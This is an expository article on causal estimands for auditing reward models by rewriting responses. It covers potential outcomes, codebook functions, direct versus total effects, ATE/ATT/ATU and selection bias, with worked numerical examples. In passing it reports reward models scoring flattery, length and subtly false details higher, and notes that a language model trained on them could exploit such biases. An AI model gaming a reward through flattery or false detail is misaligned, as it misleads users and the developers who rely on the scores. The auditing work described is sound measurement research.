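# What a reward score change under a rewrite measures: causal estimands for text attributes

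## Reward models, rewrites and potential outcomes

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Chatbot developers use these scores as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores come without explanations, so researchers audit reward models to check whether particular attributes of a response, such as length or flattery of the user, raise its score by themselves. A common method is to rewrite the response so that the attribute changes and, ideally, nothing else does, then score both versions and interpret the difference as the model's bias.

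That difference is an estimate of a causal effect, but "the effect of length" can mean several things. It depends on which responses the auditor averages over, whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and what happens to the other features that usually come with it. These effects can have different values, and the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from statistics, where researchers have long reasoned about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

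### Reward models and their uses

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. For each prompt, a person or another model looks at two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard formulation, which rests on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

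P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)],

and training adjusts the model until the choices in the data come out as probable as possible. Dividing top and bottom by exp R(x, y₁) shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives an even chance; a difference of 1 gives about 73%. If someone added 100 to every score for a given prompt, no prediction would change. This is why, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the absolute reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. An auditor can learn very little from a score of 4.2 on its own, and a good deal from the gap between two responses to the same prompt.

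The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a three-part system: collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Best-of-n selection needs no further training of the language model. The language model generates n responses to one prompt, and the response with the highest reward score is selected. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used n = 16 in its experiments. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and evaluate finished language models.

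### Why audit for attributes

All of these uses favour whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the response better. Length is the standard worry. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen responses in preference data. A reward model trained on those choices can therefore learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist.

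An attribute here is a property that a response has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0). Some attributes are defined as faults. *BiasReducer* (2026) counts sycophancy as present only where the response flatters the user or endorses a wrong or unsupported view, and verbosity only where the response is substantially longer than the request warrants. Attributes such as "contains a list" and "is longer than 200 words" are neutral descriptions, and a reward model may sometimes be right to score longer answers higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where human annotators favoured the longer answer.

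In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They took prompts about plausible-sounding events that never happened and had language models rewrite the responses to include specific, subtly false details. The false details raised the score by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51. A separate language model, judging the same pairs, preferred the responses with the false details only about 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue for finding such faults in the reward model before using it to train a language model. They concede that a language model may never learn a given bias, because the text that would exploit it can be very different from what the model ordinarily writes.

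### One response and its rewrite

The following pair comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring the effect of attributes on reward models. The attribute here is positive sentiment. The original response is from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. GPT-4o wrote the second version, and ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, scored both.

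| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (W = 1) | "Potatoes, tomatoes, greens, herbs, eggplant, and okra are popular choices." | 0.10898 |
| Rewrite (W = 0) | The same sentence, with "unpopular" for "popular" | 0.08953 |

The score fell by 0.01945. The rewrite changed only one word, but that changed the claim as well as the tone. Someone who thinks the original sentence is true will think the rewrite is false, so we cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the drop is a penalty for gloom or for error.

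Most rewrites involve longer texts, which leave more room for stray edits. Auditors try to limit these edits through their instructions. Wang and colleagues tell their rewriters to make minimal, targeted changes, to keep the approximate length, style and tone, and not to correct mistakes in the original unless the attribute requires it. Researchers now use similar rewrites to repair reward models as well as to audit them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes building training data by having a language model add one unwanted attribute to the rejected response while preserving its meaning and substance. Rewriters do not always follow such instructions, however, and one asked to change the sentiment may well fix the spelling too.

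Comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy responses in an existing dataset can give a misleading estimate of how sentiment affects reward. Reber and colleagues give an example in which the negative responses also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. The comparison then attributes the effect of these flaws to sentiment, and it can show a large "effect" of sentiment on a reward model that is entirely insensitive to it. A larger dataset with the same correlation would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Rewriting changes the sentiment of one response at a time and, in principle, leaves its typos and formatting unchanged.

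### Potential outcomes, and what is missing

Potential outcomes are the standard way to formalize the idea of a response "as it would be if only the attribute were different". Jerzy Neyman introduced them in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to causal questions in general. For a patient with a headache, one potential outcome is the pain she would have in an hour if she took a tablet, and the other is the pain she would have if she did not. The effect of the tablet on her is the difference between the two. Nobody will ever see both, because she will either take the tablet or not. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name it has had since the 1980s.

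For a reward model, let Y(1) be the response with the attribute and Y(0) the same response without it, alike in every other respect. The effect of the attribute for that response is

R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)).

Here, Y(1) and Y(0) are texts, and the outcome is the score that the reward model gives each one. This can confuse readers who know the notation from medicine, where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes themselves, such as pain scores. The reward model scores both texts with the same prompt x, so any constant it adds to all scores for that prompt cancels in the difference.

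The change of notation reflects a difference in what is unknown. In a drug trial, the researcher knows what the other treatment would have been but cannot observe the patient's response to it. An auditor can use a reward model to score any number of versions of a response, because no score affects another, but does not have the true counterfactual text, Y(0). If it were available, the auditor could score both texts and subtract to find the effect for that response.

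Feder and colleagues make the same distinction in an example about a classifier that predicts diagnoses from doctors' notes. Writing styles differ between hospitals, and one would like to know whether the prediction would change if the same patient had gone to another hospital. The survey distinguishes the counterfactual narrative, the note a doctor there would have written, from the counterfactual prediction, the classifier's output for that note. Running the classifier gives the prediction, but someone first has to imagine the note.

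One solution is to have people write the missing texts. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. They gave crowdworkers a real review and asked them to write what the diner would have written if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. From 2,299 original reviews they obtained a collection of 15,089 texts, and five further workers checked each edit. A toy example in the paper shows that even a short edit needs care. The original review uses a single "excellent" to praise both the lobster and the decor, and complains of a rude waiter. To make only the food bad, the editor writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", adding a separate "excellent" for the decor because just swapping the original adjective would have made the decor terrible too.

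*CausaLM* (2020) avoids generating counterfactual text, which it treats as a source of problems. It instead proposes training a second version of the model's internal representation that lacks the concept being studied, then comparing the predictions made with the two versions. Language models have since become good enough at rewriting that most audits of reward models now generate the counterfactual text.

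In the drug trial, randomization gives the researcher a guarantee about the average effect, even though each patient's other outcome stays hidden. Rewriting gives the auditor a number for every response, but how good that number is depends on the quality of the rewrite. In the vegetable example, 0.10898 is exactly the score of Y(1), because the original is Y(1), while 0.08953 is the score of GPT-4o's attempt at Y(0). Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a counterfactual, so whether the attempt succeeded is a matter of judgement.

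### Estimand, estimator, estimate

Suppose you want to know how long your journey to work takes on average over all the working days of the year. That average is the estimand, the quantity you are trying to learn. You time twenty journeys on days picked at random and take the mean. That procedure is the estimator, and the result, 34 minutes, is the estimate.

If you want to know your average journey time and your watch runs slow, you have a poor estimator of the right quantity. If you timed only Fridays, when the roads are empty, your measurements may be accurate, but they estimate the average Friday journey, which is a different estimand. Timing more Fridays will not bring you closer to the overall average.

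An audit of a reward model can go wrong through biased rewrites or an unrepresentative set of responses. Say the estimand is the average effect of bold type on the score, over responses to a broad mixture of prompts. To estimate it, an auditor has a language model write a version of each response with bold and a version without, scores both, and averages the differences. Wang and colleagues did this with three rewriting models and prompts drawn at random from several public datasets, and their estimate for Skywork-V2-8B was 0.39. If the rewriter also tidies the grammar whenever it adds bold type, the estimate includes the effect of the tidier grammar. If the set leaves out the kind of response the auditor cares about, the estimate may not hold for that kind. The second fault is harder to notice, because every individual step can be done well. Even within one dataset, the average effect over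 all responses can differ from the average over those that already have the attribute, or over those that lack it, and Reber and colleagues report that the gaps can be substantial.

### Counterfactual explanations are something else

The word "counterfactual" has a second meaning in this literature that is easily confused with the first. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to a model's input that would have reversed a particular decision. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, apply the idea to reward models. In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the reward model scores advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend above a vague suggestion to read a book. Making the higher-scoring advice vaguer lowers its score, but it still ranks first. Changing "practise with"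 to "copy from" reverses the order. They call the edit that reverses the order a counterfactual and the other a semifactual.

Whether an edit flips a decision depends on how close the decision was. Suppose the winning response flatters the user in each of two comparisons, and removing the flattery lowers its score by 0.5 points. If it led by 0.2 in one comparison and by 2 in the other, the edit reverses only the first result. The average effect of flattery is 0.5, while the share of decisions that flip is one half and would change if somebody replaced the losing responses with better ones. Jiang and colleagues count flips over many comparisons to summarize how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute, but this count mixes the size of the effect with the margins in the dataset. Dependence on the margin is appropriate when explaining why a particular response won, because the margin is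 part of the explanation, but it makes the flip count the wrong measure of how much a reward model rewards flattery.

### The sign of an effect

An effect here is always the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it, whichever version is the original. Wang and colleagues define their "bias strength" in the same way. The vegetable sentence's score fell by 0.01945 when GPT-4o removed its positive sentiment, so the effect of positive sentiment for that response is +0.01945. In another pair from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o lengthened an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching, and the ArmoRM score rose from 0.11335 to 0.12670, so the effect of length for that response is +0.01335.

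Abraham and colleagues instead subtract the starting text's score from the edited text's score, so the sign follows the direction of the edit. Their method would give −0.01945 for the vegetable pair. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which subtraction each paper uses. A positive effect does not by itself indicate a fault, since we would hope to find one for helpfulness.

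## What counts as changing the attribute

To treat a difference between two scores as the effect of an attribute, an auditor must first specify which texts have the attribute and what else may change when a text acquires it. Both are fairly easy to specify for "contains a list" but hard for "more helpful", so two careful auditors can measure different effects under the name "more helpful".

### The codebook function

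Political scientists ran into this problem when they began to experiment with texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of political candidates' biographies. Every biography is unique, so researchers cannot estimate the effect of a single one on a candidate's popularity. Instead, they want the effect of something many biographies share, such as a background in law. They therefore need a rule that assigns each biography a simple value, such as 1 for a lawyer and 0 for anyone else. Egami and colleagues call this rule the codebook function, g, after the manuals that human coders use to sort documents into categories.

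Several functions could carry the label "lawyer". One might check for the word itself, another might also accept "attorney", "JD" and "law school", and a third might be a person reading each biography. They will not all classify a candidate who finished law school and then opened a restaurant the same way, and an experiment would estimate a slightly different effect with each. Egami and colleagues hold that no single function g is correct, because the choice depends on the question, but they give criteria for judging one. The most useful for an auditor is label fidelity, which means that someone who goes from the label to the texts should find few surprises. They also warn that researchers are tempted to put a general label on a specific g because it makes the result more interesting. For example, an auditor might detect flattery by searching for "great question" and then report an effect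 of sycophancy.

In an audit of a reward model, g is whatever determines whether W = 1. Reber and colleagues let g depend on the prompt as well as the response, since a recipe may be helpful to someone asking about cooking but not to someone asking about history.

It also matters which responses the auditor uses to define the attribute. Suppose an auditor reads the highest-scoring responses, notices that many have a warm tone, and estimates the effect of warmth on the same responses. Egami and colleagues show that using the same documents to discover g and estimate effects risks overfitting, in which the analyst mistakes noise for an effect. They recommend splitting the documents at random, discovering g in one part and estimating the effect in the other.

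### Latent treatments

A reader can encounter "being a lawyer" only as part of a text, such as a biography, that has other features too. Social scientists call such an attribute a latent treatment. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2021) show that randomizing which text each person reads is not enough to identify a latent treatment's effect, because unmeasured features of the texts can confound it.

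Suppose a legal background raises a candidate's rating by 2 points and a university degree raises it by 5. If 90% of the lawyers' biographies mention a degree and 50% of the others do, an experiment that assigns biographies to readers at random will find an average difference of

2 + 5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 points.

The experimenter has randomized the readers correctly, but the lawyers' biographies still mention degrees more often. Interpreting the 4 points as the effect of a legal background alone requires assuming that the unmeasured features that affect the rating are unrelated to the measured one across the texts, which is false here. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) separates the effect of reading documents that carry a label (4 points in this example) from the effect of the latent treatment with the rest of the text held fixed (2 points). A simple randomized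 experiment is enough to estimate the first effect. To estimate the second, it notes, some researchers construct or select texts in which the treatment is independent of the other features, while others measure those features and adjust for them.

An auditor who naively compares the average scores of responses with and without the attribute has the same problem as this experimenter. The typos in the gloomy responses confound the comparison, just as the degrees did in the experiment.

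Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, generate texts with a language model to strengthen causal inference, including in an experiment on candidate profiles. But generated texts can still differ in more than the chosen attribute. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, steer a language model to write texts with more or less of a chosen feature. They do this with sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into separate features. They still find significant bias in naive estimates from these texts, because the words that carry the treatment also carry other information, and they add a statistical correction.

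### Intended and perceived properties

Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, point out that when we ask whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply, "polite" can refer to what the writer intends or to what the reader perceives. The effect of the writer's intention is attractive because one could actually tell some people to write politely and others not to. But the reader decides how fast to reply based on how polite the complaint seems. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the two effects are equal if intention and perception agree, the text accounts for any confounding between perception and outcome, and there is overlap, meaning that otherwise similar texts can seem polite or impolite. They consider it reasonable to assume that intention and perception agree in product reviews, because reviewers state their sentiment in stars, but this would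 be less reasonable for sarcasm.

Researchers usually observe neither the intention nor the perception. They have a label from a classifier or a word list, which is sometimes wrong. Let ε₀ be the share of texts labelled polite that readers find impolite, and ε₁ the share labelled impolite that readers find polite. If politeness has the same effect τ in every text, the result that Pryzant and colleagues prove reduces to

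effect estimated with the label = τ × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁).

With 10% errors of each kind, a true effect of 1.0 appears as 0.8. This holds only if the analyst also adjusts for the rest of the text. Without that adjustment, the bias can be arbitrarily large.

In a rewrite audit, the intended property is the one named in the instruction to the rewriter. The perceived property is harder to identify, because a reward model returns only a score. We could count an attribute as perceived if a simple classifier can recover it from the model's internal activity, but a model may represent an attribute without using it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the strength of a text's commitment to a claim can be recovered from the internals of language models. In the paper's own tests, language models judging scientific claims still missed most changes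 in that strength. We could instead count an attribute as perceived whenever it moves the score, but that would be circular, since a reward model could then never detect flattery and be indifferent to it.

Most audits don't need to establish whether the reward model itself registers the attribute. The score is a fixed function of the prompt and the text, so an auditor can have people or a labelling model decide which texts are polite, then measure how the score differs between polite and impolite texts. If the effect is zero, the reward model may not register politeness at all, or it may register politeness and give it no weight, and the auditor can't tell which from the scores.

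### The instruction is part of the treatment

*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) defines the intervention as a transformation of the text, such as having a language model rephrase a post to express more anger while preserving everything else. When a model does the rewriting, changing the instruction generally changes the attribute it modifies, as Reber and colleagues point out. They compare asking for a response that is "more helpful" with asking for one that is "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification". Given the shorter instruction, a rewriter might add facts, put the steps in a better order or close with some encouragement. The longer instruction directs it towards adding facts.

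Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* uses the example of weight loss, which can result from exercise, diet, depression, cancer or amputation. "Thirty minutes of vigorous exercise a day" is a much clearer treatment. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that lowering the weight of a group of obese people may affect their mortality differently depending on whether they exercise or have liposuction, and that "the effect of obesity" is therefore ill defined until someone specifies the intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, under this rule, obesity could no longer count as a cause and epidemiologists would study only interventions.

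Auditors can avoid much of this dispute, because they know exactly what they asked the rewriter to do and can publish it. They still have to decide how to describe the result. VanderWeele and Hernán study, among other quantities, effects defined by fixing how often each version of the treatment occurs. For a rewrite audit, such an effect is a weighted average,

effect of "more helpful" = p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + p₃τ₃,

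where p is the share of rewrites that use a given version and τ is that version's effect. Say that adding facts raises the score by 0.8, reordering the steps raises it by 0.3, and encouragement lowers it by 0.1. A rewriter that does these things 70%, 20% and 10% of the time gives an effect of 0.61. One that does them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time gives 0.33. Neither figure is a mistake, but they answer different questions. Averaging over several rewriting models, as Wang and colleagues did, gives the effect for a mixture of their habits.

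Even length can be increased in different ways, because the added words must have some content. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. In one answer, a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it spelled out the abbreviation and explained the first item, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.13385 to 0.17354. That increase is the effect of lengthening the answer by adding explanation. Saying everything twice would also have made the answer longer, but we have no reason to expect the same gain.

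### Direct and total effects

Changing one attribute often changes another. The definition given earlier, which Reber and colleagues use, holds everything else about the response fixed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a different definition in Crome, their method for training reward models. Their ideal counterfactual sets one attribute to a new value, "considering its causal effects on other features", and holds only the background factors behind the answer fixed. In causal inference terms, the first definition gives a direct effect and the second a total effect.

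Suppose a 120-word answer has no citations, and adding three brings it to 165 words. An invented reward model gives these scores to four versions:

| | 120 words | 165 words |
|---|---|---|
| No citations | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Three citations | 2.30 | 2.75 |

Write Y(w, m) for the answer with citations (w = 1) or without them (w = 0) at a length of m words. The total effect lets the length follow:

R(x, Y(1, 165)) − R(x, Y(0, 120)) = 2.75 − 2.00 = 0.75.

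The direct effect of adding citations is the change in score with length held fixed. At 120 words it is 2.30 − 2.00 = 0.30, and at 165 words it is 2.75 − 2.60 = 0.15. The two differ because citations raise this reward model's score less in a longer answer, so anyone reporting a direct effect has to give the length. Most of the total effect comes from the additional words, which account for 0.45 of the 0.75 if we add the citations first and then lengthen the answer.

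Both definitions have problems in practice. To fit three citations into 120 words, the rewriter has to cut 45 words of something else. If it cuts an example, the "direct" effect includes the loss of the example. An auditor can hold a few chosen features fixed, but almost never all of them. The total effect depends on which person or language model does the writing, because writers differ in how much text they add with the citations. One may add three bare names, while another introduces each source with a sentence.

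Srivastava and colleagues prompt Crome's rewriter to try to change other attributes as little as possible, so the procedure is closer to the all-else-fixed definition than its ideal counterfactual suggests. They accept that some features will still change, such as length when an answer becomes clearer. To keep the reward model from learning to reward these features, they also pair the two answers with an unrelated question and train the model to treat them as tied, since neither answers that question.

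The choice of definition determines what counts as a rewrite error. If the auditor wants the direct effect at 120 words, the 45 additional words are an off-target change and produce a rewrite error of 0.45. If the auditor wants the total effect, they are part of the intended change. A spelling correction is off-target under both definitions. Reber and colleagues try to cancel such errors by rewriting each response a second time, back to its original attribute value, and comparing the two rewrites. This cancels spelling corrections, which the rewriter makes in both directions, but not length that is added and removed with the citations, so their estimate would still be 0.75 here. Features that only tend to accompany citations in ordinary writing, such as a formal tone, are a separate case because adding citations need not cause them.

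### Presence and dose

A rewrite can introduce an attribute that was absent, for example by adding the first citation to an answer, or change the degree of one that was already there. Crome's rewrites often change the degree, upgrading answers that are weak on an attribute and degrading answers that are strong on it. A degraded answer may still be fairly clear or fairly accurate. Instructions such as "longer" and "angrier" don't specify the size of the increase.

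When an auditor converts a quantity into a yes-or-no attribute, the attribute no longer records the size of the change, or dose. VanderWeele and Hernán treat this as another source of multiple versions. For example, if W = 1 means "longer than 200 words", a rewrite from 190 to 210 words changes W from 0 to 1, and so does a rewrite from 50 to 600. If each word adds 0.002 to the score, the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.04 and the second an effect of 1.10. The average effect over many rewrites then depends on how many words the rewriter adds, so two auditors with different rewriters could report different "length bias" for the same reward model.

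The simplest precaution is to report the dose next to the effect, for example "0.31 for an average of 140 added words". Dividing the effect by the dose gives an effect per word, but this is a fair summary only if every word counts about equally. A reward model's score might rise with the first citation and not with the next nine, in which case an average effect per citation would describe none of them. When an attribute can be counted, auditors can test several doses and plot the scores. Warmth and confidence have no natural unit. Steering a language model, as Feldman and colleagues do, may provide an adjustable setting, but that setting records how strongly the experimenter steered the writing model and may be a poor guide to how warm the text became. Auditors also can't assume that rewrites that add an attribute change it by as much as rewrites that remove it.

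### Texts the attribute does not fit

Some texts can't usefully be said to have or lack an attribute. In one conversation that Reber and colleagues took from HH-RLHF, a user asks how to fold clothes uniformly, and the assistant asks whether the clothes should always be the same size or perfectly square. This question has no clear sentiment, but it was labeled negative (W = 0) in the data. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, which produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A reward model may well score that version lower, and the drop would measure the effect of very odd prose.

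The problem arises when a codebook function has only two values. Egami and colleagues mention sorting social media posts into positive, negative and neutral, and the question about clothes would have fit a third category like this. The auditor can then leave the neutral texts out, or use them as a baseline and measure the effect of moving from neutral to positive, which is a different estimand from moving from negative to positive. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined. Pryzant and colleagues similarly dropped three- and four-star reviews and compared five-star reviews with one- and two-star reviews. Leaving texts out is reasonable, but the resulting average no longer covers them.

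### Checking that the change was made

Even a well-defined change may fail to appear in the rewrite. Reber and colleagues recommend a cycle of generating rewrites, reading them and adjusting the instruction. When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an explicit instruction not to. One of their published samples shows why checking only the target attribute is not enough. In the original response, the assistant asks the user to clarify what "task rabbit" means. Told to make the response positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained what the service does, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.07668 to 0.10774. A sentiment classifier would probably approve this rewrite, but a reader can see that it replaced the request for clarification with an answer.

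A second language model can check thousands of rewrites faster than a person can, but it can miss changes to the attribute. In a study by Chen and colleagues, edits made scientific sentences claim more than the evidence supported. Scope edits widened what a claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Strength edits made a claim more definite, for example by deleting "may". A verifier from a different model family than the editor checked the edited sentences and also recorded whether each one claimed more than the original. It flagged this increase in 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits.

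These pairs had no human labels, so some of the edits may have failed. But three annotators examined 288 edits of the same kinds, and the majority confirmed the intended change in 81% of the scope edits and 90% of the strength edits, so the verifier probably missed many changes that people can see. An earlier version of the pipeline kept an edit only if the verifier labeled the claim as having grown, and it rejected all 12 strength edits. Chen and colleagues stopped filtering edits with the verifier and relied on human judgments instead. The same kind of filter could mislead an audit of reward models, which are themselves modified language models and may miss the same changes as the verifier. If so, keeping only the changes that a language model detects would make the reward model look more sensitive than it is.

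Using no filter also has a drawback, because failed rewrites pull the average towards zero. The annotators confirmed all 25 edits that extended a claim to a neighbouring field, but only 26 of 45 that turned a single observation into a standing fact. If both changes had a true effect of 1.0 and failed edits left the score unchanged, an audit without a filter would give 1.00 for the first and 0.58 for the second, a gap caused entirely by the rewriter's failures.

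Chen and colleagues also needed edits that left the claim unchanged. Their editor lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like padding but assert something new. In the first batch of 46 edits, most annotators judged that the claim had changed in 67.4% of cases. Three revisions of the prompt did not fix this. A program that rejected sentences containing listed phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

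The annotators still disagreed about another kind of lengthening, which expanded "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One of the three usually thought such an addition changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. The codebook had no rule for these additions. Chen and colleagues have since written one, under which the addition leaves the claim's scope unchanged. They did not apply it to the existing labels, and they excluded edits of this kind as not measurable.

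## Three averages: all responses, those with the attribute, those without it

Each response in an audit set has its own effect. Auditors usually report the average of these effects, and that average depends on which responses they include.

Write r₁ for the reward of the version with the attribute, R(X, Y(1)), and r₀ for the reward of the version without it, R(X, Y(0)). Reber and colleagues define three averages for reward models:

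ATE = E[r₁ − r₀]

ATT = E[r₁ − r₀ | W = 1]

ATU = E[r₁ − r₀ | W = 0]

E is an average, and the vertical bar restricts it to responses with the stated value of W. The average treatment effect (ATE) covers every response in the set. The average effect on the treated (ATT) is how much reward the responses with the attribute would lose, on average, without it. The average effect on the untreated (ATU) is how much reward the responses without the attribute would gain, on average, from having it.

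The names come from studies of medicines and social programmes. According to *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022), the ATT is important in programme evaluation, where the usual question is what a programme did for its participants. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends the ATU, which it calls the ATC, for planning the extension of a programme to people outside it. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) considers the ATE more appropriate for deciding whether to treat everyone.

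In a rewrite audit, the auditor scores a response that has a list to get r₁, then removes the list and scores the rewrite to approximate r₀. For a response with no list, the original score is r₀, and the auditor adds a list to approximate r₁. Rewrites that remove lists therefore estimate the ATT, rewrites that add lists estimate the ATU, and estimating the ATE requires both.

### How the averages are related

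Suppose that an audit set has n responses and that a share p of them have the attribute. The effects of the np responses with the attribute add up to np × ATT, and the effects of the others add up to n(1 − p) × ATU. Adding the two totals and dividing by n gives

ATE = p·ATT + (1 − p)·ATU.

The ATE therefore lies between the other two averages, closer to the average for the larger group. If 90% of the responses have the attribute, the ATT gets 90% of the weight in the ATE. The share p depends on the audit set, so two auditors can measure the same ATT and ATU for one reward model and still report different ATEs if their sets have different shares.

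All three averages are equal if the attribute has the same effect on every response. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), a review of methods for comparing similar treated and untreated units, notes that researchers often make this assumption. When effects vary, researchers generally estimate an average over a population chosen based on the research question and the available data. The three averages can still be equal in that case, as long as the average effect is the same for responses with the attribute and responses without it. They differ when the attribute is more common among responses where it has a larger, or a smaller, effect.

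### A worked example

In this invented example, a reward model gives the following scores to 100 chatbot answers, half of them to how-to questions and half to requests for an opinion.

| | Answers with a list | Answers without a list | Reward without a list (r₀) | Reward with a list (r₁) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to answers | 40 | 10 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Opinion answers | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

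This reward model favours numbered steps for replacing a bicycle tyre and penalizes a bulleted opinion about a novel. Fifty of the answers have lists, so p = 0.5. Of those fifty, 40 are how-to answers and 10 are opinions:

ATT = [40 × 2 + 10 × (−1)] / 50 = 70 / 50 = 1.4.

The proportions are reversed among the answers without lists:

ATU = [10 × 2 + 40 × (−1)] / 50 = −20 / 50 = −0.4.

Over all 100 answers,

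ATE = [50 × 2 + 50 × (−1)] / 100 = 0.5,

which matches 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4).

Two auditors could test the same reward model on the same 100 answers, with perfect rewrites, and still disagree about whether it is biased for or against lists. The one who removes lists from the answers that have them will report that lists raise the score by 1.4, while the one who adds lists to the other answers will report that lists lower it by 0.4. Both measurements are correct, because the sign of the effect here depends on which answers the auditor averages over.

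The sign of the ATE can also depend on how the auditor collected the answers. Suppose only 10% of the chatbot's answers contain lists, and the auditor samples 50 answers with lists and 50 without in order to have enough of each. If the ATT and ATU are 1.4 and −0.4, the average over the sample is 0.5, but the average over the chatbot's answers is

0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.22.

With these values, the ATE is negative whenever fewer than about 22% of answers have lists. An auditor who oversamples a rare attribute can correct for this by estimating the ATT and the ATU separately and weighting each by its group's share of the population of interest. Reber and colleagues also compute the two averages separately, but weight each by its group's share of the dataset, so their ATE describes that dataset.

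### The naive comparison and selection bias

Without any rewrites, an auditor can still compare the mean reward of responses that have the attribute with the mean reward of those that lack it:

naive comparison = E[r₁ | W = 1] − E[r₀ | W = 0].

Both terms are easy to compute, because each response is scored as it stands. To see how the result relates to the ATT, subtract and add E[r₀ | W = 1], the mean reward that the responses with the attribute would get without it:

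naive comparison = {E[r₁ | W = 1] − E[r₀ | W = 1]} + {E[r₀ | W = 1] − E[r₀ | W = 0]}

= ATT + selection bias.

Selection bias is the difference in mean reward that would remain between the two groups if no response had the attribute. In the example, the answers with lists have a mean reward of (40 × 5 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 4.0, and the answers without lists have a mean of (10 × 3 + 40 × 1) / 50 = 1.4. The naive comparison therefore gives a difference of 2.6, which is larger than the effect of a list on any answer in the set. Without their lists, the answers in the first group would have a mean of (40 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 2.6, so the selection bias is 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2. It arises because most of the answers with lists are how-to answers, which this reward model scores higher with or without a list.

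The naive comparison is even further from the ATE. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, derives the relation

naive comparison = ATE + selection bias + (1 − p)(ATT − ATU),

and calls the last term heterogeneous treatment effect bias. It follows from the earlier identity, because ATT − ATE = (1 − p)(ATT − ATU). For the lists, 2.6 = 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9. The 0.9 arises because lists are concentrated in the answers that benefit from them.

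Either kind of bias can occur without the other. If every answer scored 1 without a list, selection bias would be zero and the naive comparison would be 1.4, which equals the ATT but is nearly three times the ATE. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* suggests simulating a case like this as an exercise. If lists instead raised every score by the same amount, the last term would be zero and the selection bias of 1.2 would remain. Reber and colleagues' example of gloomy responses with more typos is of this second kind, because sentiment has zero effect on every response's score when the reward model ignores it.

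In each row of this table, 50 of the 100 answers have lists. The reward model is the same in every row, but which answers have lists varies, so comparing the rows shows how much the results depend on where the attribute occurs.

| How-to answers with lists | Opinion answers with lists | ATT | ATU | ATE | Selection bias | Naive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
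| 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

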